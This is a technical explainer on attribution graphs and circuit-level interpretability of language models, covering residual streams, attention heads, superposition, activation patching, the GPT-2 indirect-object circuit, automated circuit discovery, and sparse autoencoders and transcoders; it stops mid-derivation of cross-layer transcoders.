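# Attribution graphs and circuit-level explanations of generative model behaviour

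## How a language model produces a token

An attribution graph maps the internal steps by which a generative model produced one particular output. Researchers compute it by replacing parts of the model with components that people can interpret, then measuring how much each component contributes to the next. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

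A generative model produces text, images or other content, whereas a discriminative model maps an input to a label or a score. A language model is a generative model that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

One prompt in the Haiku study was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and it gets from prompt to answer using only a few kinds of step.

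### Tokens and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) examines small transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Spacing affected how text was split. "Ralph" with a space in front was one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph became "R" and "alph". If every word of the Dallas prompt is a single token, the prompt has ten tokens, counting the colon.

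For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream does no computation beyond this addition, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers.

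Each transformer layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Writing $h_0$ for the embeddings and $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, the contents are a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k \right)$$

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a fixed input, this step is close to multiplying by a constant, so the sum still holds.

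Much of circuit analysis relies on this additivity. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 3 can affect layer 30 directly, without involving the layers in between. Multiplying the early layer's output matrix by the late layer's input matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. These describe how strongly the two layers are connected, even though the model has no explicit weights between them.

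### Attention heads

At the last position of the Dallas prompt, the stream begins with only the embedding of "is". A transformer with no layers would have to predict the next token from that embedding alone. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Only attention heads move information between positions, so "Dallas" can affect the answer only if they carry information from its position to the last one.

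A head copies information from earlier token positions to a later one, and each attention layer has several heads running in parallel. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. Apart from a scaling constant, the head adds the following to the stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left( x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \right)$$

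The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern, the weights that set how much the head takes from each position. The softmax function makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ (query, key, value and output) come from training.

Written this way, the head has two parts. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, appears only in the attention pattern and determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, acts on the vector at each source position separately and determines what the head copies and in what form. Suppose a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.8. The head then transforms the vector at "Dallas" with the OV circuit, multiplies it by 0.8, and adds the result to the stream at "is". By the later layers, the vector at "Dallas" may contain much more than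 the original embedding, so the head may be copying a result that earlier layers computed there.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes some simple attention heads by what their OV circuits do to a concept X. The OV circuit turns "X is here" into "say X" in a copying head, and into "the token before this one was X" in a previous-token head.

The split between the QK and OV circuits also explains some odd mistakes. In a model with a single attention layer, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit matches "in" or "at" with the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit maps "keep" to both "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit handles all three words together. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

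"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a thought experiment that later work on attribution graphs turned into a working method. The model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the only non-linear step is the softmax that produces the attention patterns, and its output is now constant. The second run therefore cannot be used to explain why the heads attended to particular tokens.

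### MLP layers and the choice of a token

The MLP layer processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each neuron uses its own row of $W_1$ to compute a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ to the sum, and adds its own column of $W_2$, multiplied by the result, to the stream. For $\sigma$, the original transformer uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads route information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. Getting from "Dallas" to "Texas" looks like such a retrieval.

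After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program running the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

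Since the final vector is a sum, the logit for "Austin" is also a sum once the normalisation factor is fixed, and we can calculate how much any head or neuron added to it directly. Indirect effects are harder to calculate. An early head's output may matter mainly because a later MLP layer responds to it, and that response passes through $\sigma$, so contributions no longer simply add up. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by studying models with one or two layers and no MLPs. They reported much less success with MLP layers and considered this a major weakness of their work.

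### Neurons, superposition and features

An obvious way to study an MLP layer is to find out what each neuron responds to and read the computation off the weights between neurons. Researchers had tried this on image classifiers, which are discriminative models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier called InceptionV1 and found many neurons with a clear function, such as detecting dog heads or curves at a particular angle. They also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they optimised images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no apparent shared property.

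Neurons with several unrelated meanings are called polysemantic. They make a model's weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five unrelated meanings each may represent any of 25 relationships. The problem looked worse in language models, where neurons with a single clear meaning seemed to be rare.

Olah and colleagues guessed at the cause. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, and the term now names the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This is geometrically possible because, although a space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions *almost* at right angles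 grows exponentially with $n$.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network would actually use that room. They trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew the true concepts in advance. In one experiment a network had to squeeze 20 values into 5 and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

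When the 20 values were usually all active, the network stored the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the values sparser, so that most were zero most of the time, the network began to store more than five, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five.

Two concepts can share one number, with the first stored as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is active, the stored number is 1, and the readout is 1 for the first concept and −1 for the second. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so both values are recovered exactly. If both concepts are active, they cancel to 0 and the network loses both. Sharing therefore causes little error only when the concepts rarely occur together. This is often true in ordinary text, because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

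The experiment established that networks can store concepts in superposition, but not that large language models do, and the paper said it was very unclear what would carry over. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis, pointing to evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every concept. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1.

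Still, the hypothesis shaped what the field did next. If concepts do not line up with neurons, the unit of analysis has to be something else, and the name for that unit is a feature. For Olah and colleagues a feature was a direction: a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, of which a single neuron is a special case. On this view, when "Texas" and "capital" are both present at some position, the vector there is roughly

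$$a_{\text{Texas}}\, d_{\text{Texas}} + a_{\text{capital}}\, d_{\text{capital}} + \dots$$

where each $d$ is a fixed direction and each $a$ is the strength of that feature on this input.

Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of a feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" considered several and warned against committing to one too early. Barez and colleagues give a stricter definition than most, requiring a feature's activation to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. By that standard, a direction that activates on mentions of Texas is only a candidate feature until someone shows that altering it changes the model's behaviour about Texas. Even then, it may be one of several places where the model represents the concept.

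In work on attribution graphs, a feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. Researchers find features by training a second network on the model's activations. A person or another model then names a feature by looking at passages of text where it is active. Lindsey and colleagues treat features as the basic units of computation inside the model, but concede that their notion of what a feature is "remains fuzzy".

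### Circuits

Olah and colleagues introduced the concept of a circuit along with that of a feature. They define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them in adjacent layers. For example, each curve detector in InceptionV1 takes input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights trace the curve when plotted as an image, and the weights from simpler detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The group set weights by hand to match this description, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

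A transformer needs a wider definition of a circuit because the influence of one position on another depends on attention patterns that change with every input, and because the residual stream connects distant layers. The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with at least two attention layers. Suppose a text contains "Jane Okafor" and later repeats "Jane". At "Okafor", a previous-token head in the first layer adds to the stream the information that the preceding token was "Jane". At the second "Jane", the QK circuit of the induction head in the second layer matches that information, so the head attends to "Okafor", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Okafor" as the next token. Neither head could do this alone, so the circuit consists of both heads and their connection through the stream.

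"Circuit" is now used even more broadly, for almost any subgraph whose edges someone has measured. For Barez and colleagues, the nodes of a circuit may be attention heads, MLP layers or single features, and the edges represent any flow of information between them. The QK and OV circuits keep their names from the older framework, although each is only half of an attention head. Some researchers look for a capability circuit, a small set of components that reproduces a model's performance on a dataset of similar questions, such as comparisons of two numbers. Others trace how features interact on a single input.

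An attribution graph tries to identify which internal steps led a model to produce a particular token on a single prompt, and how much each step contributed. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) contrasts attribution graphs with a global analysis, which would allow researchers to reason about the model more broadly. Even for a single prompt, the output doesn't show which steps produced it. A model could reach "Austin", the right answer to the Dallas prompt, by working out Texas and then its capital, or by reciting the end of a sentence it had memorised in training. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both at work together.

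## Observational description and mechanistic explanation

Suppose a researcher studies the Dallas prompt and reports that "the model represents Texas". This could mean that information about Texas is present inside the model. It could also mean that this information affects the answer, or that the model works out Texas first and uses it to find Austin. The claims grow stronger in that order, and evidence for a weaker one doesn't establish a stronger one.

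### Three readings of "the model represents Texas"

Researchers usually test for presence with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activations. Here they would run the model on many city names, record the residual stream at each name, and train the probe to predict the state. If the probe does well on cities outside its training data, the stream contains information about the state.

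Information that a probe finds in a model's activations may have been there before the model computed anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations at their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When the researchers kept the embeddings but gave every layer random weights, probes at the last layer still reached about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so the model does add some geographical structure, but a probe's score alone doesn't separate what the layers computed from what the input already contained.

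Other kinds of observation have similar gaps. An attention map may show that a head at "is" took most of its input from "Dallas", but not what the OV circuit copied or whether any later layer used it. A feature's label only summarises the passages where the feature is active. If a user asks the model how it got "Austin" and it replies that Dallas is in Texas, the reply is more generated text, and a model that had memorised the whole sentence might give the same one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which such explanations were often unfaithful to the computation.

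Showing that the information matters requires an intervention, which is a change to an internal activation made to see what happens downstream. For example, a researcher could run the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", take an activation from that run, and insert it into the Dallas run. If the answer becomes "Sacramento", the activation carried information that determines the answer. That information could be the city rather than the state. An early activation at "Dallas" mostly identifies the city, so replacing it would change the answer even in a model that went directly from Dallas to Austin.

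A mechanistic explanation is more specific than an observational description. One might be that an MLP layer retrieves "Texas" at the "Dallas" position, an attention head carries it to the "is" position, and a later layer combines it with "capital" to raise the logit of "Austin". Testing this requires intervening on the individual steps. If the explanation is correct, replacing only the representation of Texas with that of California, while leaving "Dallas" in the prompt, should make the model answer "Sacramento".

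Philosophers of science distinguish description from explanation in much the same way. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. By this standard, a list of important components is only part of an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) likewise require an explanation to give a step-by-step causal chain rather than a statistical correlation. They also require it to refer to real entities within the model and make testable predictions.

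It is less clear which entities count as parts of a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a step in a mechanism, or explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic. In a transformer, heads, neurons and features could all serve as the parts, depending on what the researcher wants to know.

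### Activation patching

The standard way to find out which components matter is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. For the Dallas prompt, these would be:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the Dallas prompt and save its activations.
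2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run it on the Oakland prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched run moves the answer back towards "Austin", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers repeat the patched run for each component they want to compare.

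The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Writing LD for this quantity, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7, so the component restores half of the original preference. A component that raises the logits of all capitals equally has no effect on this measure, because the increases cancel in the difference.

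Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run to see how the output changes. Either way, patching only detects components whose activations differ between the two prompts. The word "capital" comes before the city, so the activations at its position are identical in the Dallas and Oakland runs, and patching them has no effect. To find out how the model uses "capital", a researcher would need a different corrupted prompt.

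### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used patching to explain a complete behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

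Ordinary patching can't show whether a head acts on the logits directly or through other heads, because changing its output affects every later component that uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which inserts the replacement activation only along chosen paths, such as from one head to the logits or to another head's query. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

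They started at the logits and worked backwards. Patching the direct paths to the logits turned up three heads that strongly favoured the right name and two that worked against it. They named the three helpful heads name movers and looked for heads that affected their queries, which led to four more. The values of those four in turn depended on heads active at the second "John". The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types:

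| Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Attend to "went" and write a similar position signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | final "to" | Use that signal to reduce the name movers' attention to both "John" tokens |
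| Name movers | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | Take over if the name movers stop working |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

Patching located most of these heads, but establishing the roles in the table required further experiments. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name and applied a head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they built prompts that separated the identity of the repeated name from its position. Both affected where the name movers attended, but position mattered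 more.

When the researchers disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying. An intervention meant to measure a head's importance can therefore change what other heads do.

Redundancy of this kind also makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. With every head outside the circuit fixed at an average activation, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when the heads were a random set or a whole type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks something that the model can use. The study also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model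 couldn't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

The explanation did yield a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, it should struggle when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

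### How the corruption affects the result

Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the main heads of this circuit with ordinary activation patching on 500 prompts, corrupting only the second "John". They replaced it with the other name in one version and added random noise to its embedding in the second. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

When the measure was the probability of the right name, swapping the names found three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. Using noise found two S-inhibition heads, no name movers and one duplicate-token head. Every head found by either method was in the published circuit, so the main problem was failing to find heads. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead allowed almost every variant to find all three name movers.

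Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in training. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so the corruption had disrupted the mechanism as well as removed information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens instead of adding noise where possible.

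They also advise against measuring probability, because it cannot fall below zero. After the name swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head that lowered it further could have little measurable effect. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two negative name movers, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

### Automated search and attribution patching

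Wang and colleagues did much of their work by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the repeated patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph of connected attention heads and MLP layers. Starting at the output and working backwards, ACDC replaces the activation on one edge with its corrupted value and removes the edge for good if

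$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current subgraph, $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much their predicted probabilities differ. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. However, it tended to miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers, and its results depended heavily on the threshold and the metric.

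ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each activation. If $L$ is the measure of performance and $e$ the activation on an edge, then

$$L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{clean}} \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

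with the gradient taken at the clean activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept the highest-scoring edges and matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

This is odd, because the scores approximated real patching poorly. On a task about completing Python documentation, the R² between the two sets of scores was only 0.27. For the edges with the largest errors, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the initial slope overstated the effect. The benchmark may partly explain the discrepancy, because it rewards finding the edges in circuits that people identified, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect. The indirect-object circuit, for example, failed its own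 hardest test of completeness.

A later variant averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean activations. It is the recommended default in CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen discovery algorithms. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who describe the library in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that circuit scores also depend on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. The choice between setting activations to zero, to an average or to values from another prompt can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

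### From important components to attribution graphs

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single system to find circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. For the test case "The capital of France is", the system returned a circuit of 650 edges after a short period of further training. The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.892, where 1 means that its predictions match the full model's. Even if all 650 edges matter, a reader of the list still won't know how the model gets from France to Paris. Khadka notes that the method automates only the search for circuits and does not explain what each component computes.

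Circuits found over a dataset can blend several mechanisms. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measured which edges mattered when Gemma 2 2B added two numbers. The important edges depended on whether the longer number came first or second, and accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20% between the two orders.

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, and most of its nodes are features that people can try to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compute the graph from an ordinary run, without a corrupted prompt or an intervention. Each edge is the source node's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. The graph is thus a hypothesis about what each step computes and how the steps combine.

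Attribution graphs differ from attribution patching, despite the similar name. An attribution graph breaks down the activations that occurred on a prompt, while attribution patching estimates how the output would change if an activation took its value from another prompt. A graph for the Dallas prompt can therefore show contributions from "capital", which patching between the Dallas and Oakland prompts cannot detect because both contain that word.

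The edges in an attribution graph are exact only for a substitute model. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with more readable components, add back the remaining errors and freeze the attention patterns. The substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt being studied, but they note that it may not use the same mechanism. An edge from "Texas" to "Austin" is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by perturbing features in that model. The label "Texas" also rests on observational evidence, with the weaknesses described above.

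### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that supposedly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a deeper form of the same problem. It collects cases in which methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The methods include probes, causal methods such as circuit discovery, and sparse autoencoders, which find features in a similar way to the components used for attribution graphs. An attribution graph with sensible labels is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how a model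 works.

The paper's first remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the real network and $T_b$ is the score for the $b$-th of $B$ random ones, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

One experiment used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none performed statistically distinguishably from probes on the random copies. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the tokens.

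These experiments test only probes. Conmy and colleagues provide some earlier, more reassuring evidence about circuits. They ran their search methods on both trained and reset networks, and all the methods matched the full model's predictions much better on the trained networks, although two alternatives to ACDC had some success on the reset ones.

Causal methods face a further problem called overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. For example, a network might copy its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and output 1 if either node is 1. The output always equals $X$. If a researcher sets $B$ to 0, the circuit containing only $A$ still reproduces the output perfectly, and the same is true of the circuit containing only $B$ if $A$ is set to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because they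 are the same size. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same example to justify their test of completeness, and their backup heads are a similar case.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, in experiments on small networks, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. Some of these differences are harmless, since an account in terms of attention heads and one in terms of features may both be true. But "only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" contradict each other, so at most one can correctly describe the mechanism.

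*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions $q$ the explanation $e$ should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure error. Its overall error is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

where $D$ is the size of the error on one question. If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them, along with the uncertainty in the estimate.

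More interventions can narrow the set of candidate circuits. In the example, setting $A$ to 1 makes the full network output 1 whatever the input, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts an output of 0 when $X$ is 0, so it is ruled out. Setting $B$ to 1 likewise rules out the circuit containing only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. The interventions to add are obvious in this example, but in a large model a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose it is still an open problem.

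## Replacing the model's MLP layers with readable features

To draw an attribution graph, researchers have to measure how much one feature affects another. Once the attention patterns are fixed, the main obstacle is the non-linearity in the MLP layers. Researchers therefore replace these layers with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through readable features.

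### Why sparse autoencoders were not enough

Transcoders grew out of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rebuilds it from a small number of active features:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

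An SAE describes the model's state at one point. If one SAE finds a "Dallas" feature in the input to an MLP layer and another finds a "Texas" feature in the output, neither shows how the layer computed "Texas" from "Dallas". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that SAE features are usually combinations of many neurons. Tracing the connection could therefore mean accounting for an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own non-linearity.

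Gradients offer a shortcut. If $z$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ that of the later one and $y$ the MLP layer's activation, the estimated contribution is

$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on how strongly each neuron is active, so it changes with every input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one prompt. From that prompt alone, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to activate the later one. Averaging over many prompts shows how the features interact in general, but not how they interact on any single prompt.

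### Imitating a computation

Dunefsky and colleagues solved this by changing the training target. Their transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP layer's input $x$ and learns to match the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

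Other researchers had suggested the idea without exploring it. Ge, Zhu and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024).

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, the direction in the input that activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation $z_i$. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token position, is

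$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its dot product with a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to that feature's input. On a prompt where the "Texas" feature's activation is 1, it adds 0.4. If the two features are at different positions, the connection runs through an attention head, and the product also includes the head's OV circuit and attention weight.

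A transcoder makes tracing easier even though it also has a non-linearity. Ge and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. The ReLU sits inside units that people can often interpret, few of these units are active on any token, and everything between one unit and the next is linear. Ge and colleagues call the resulting property "edge invariance". If the "Texas" feature was the main cause of the "say Austin" feature on one prompt, it should usually activate "say Austin" on other prompts too, unless other features inhibit it.

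Because these connections don't depend on the prompt, researchers can study a feature without reading any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on randomly chosen features in GPT-2 small. They traced one feature back to earlier features, then multiplied the encoder vectors of those earlier features by the model's token embeddings to see which tokens activated them. The tokens included semicolons, surnames, an opening bracket and years such as 1973. They guessed that the feature activated on semicolons between academic citations, and the passages that activated it most strongly confirmed this. This is better evidence than a label written after reading those passages, because the guess could have been wrong.

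Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the interpretability of transcoder and SAE features. They examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M, a small language model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The difference is small, and a feature's readability is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which SAEs whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

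A second test put the transcoder or SAE into the model and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. At similar sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so the comparison may be biased in their favour. To be preferable to SAEs, though, transcoders mainly need to do no worse, because their advantage is that researchers can trace connections through them.

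Transcoders can also explain a behaviour with fewer features than the number of neurons it would take. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", a handful of transcoder features in one layer of GPT-2 small recovered most of the model's ability to choose a later year, while matching this took many more neurons. Including one particular feature made performance much worse, apparently because it raised the logits of all years about equally.

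### Cross-layer transcoders

Researchers can train a separate per-layer transcoder (PLT) for every MLP layer, with each feature writing only to its own layer's output. The resulting graphs tend to be repetitive. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen features.

One possible reason is that, in many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. The normalisation before each read then shrinks older information relative to newer information. To keep "Copenhagen" readable, the model has to amplify it repeatedly, and PLTs need a new feature each time.

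A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids much of this repetition because its features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. For a model with $L$ layers, the activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \operatorname{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer and $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ is the layer's encoder matrix. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold $\theta$ and sets it to zero otherwise:

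$$\operatorname{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.8 stays at 0.8, while an input of 0.3 becomes 0. An ordinary ReLU would leave the 0.3 unchanged. Each feature can learn its own threshold, which removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones.

The CLT then reconstructs the output of the MLP layer at $\ell$ by adding up what the features at this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

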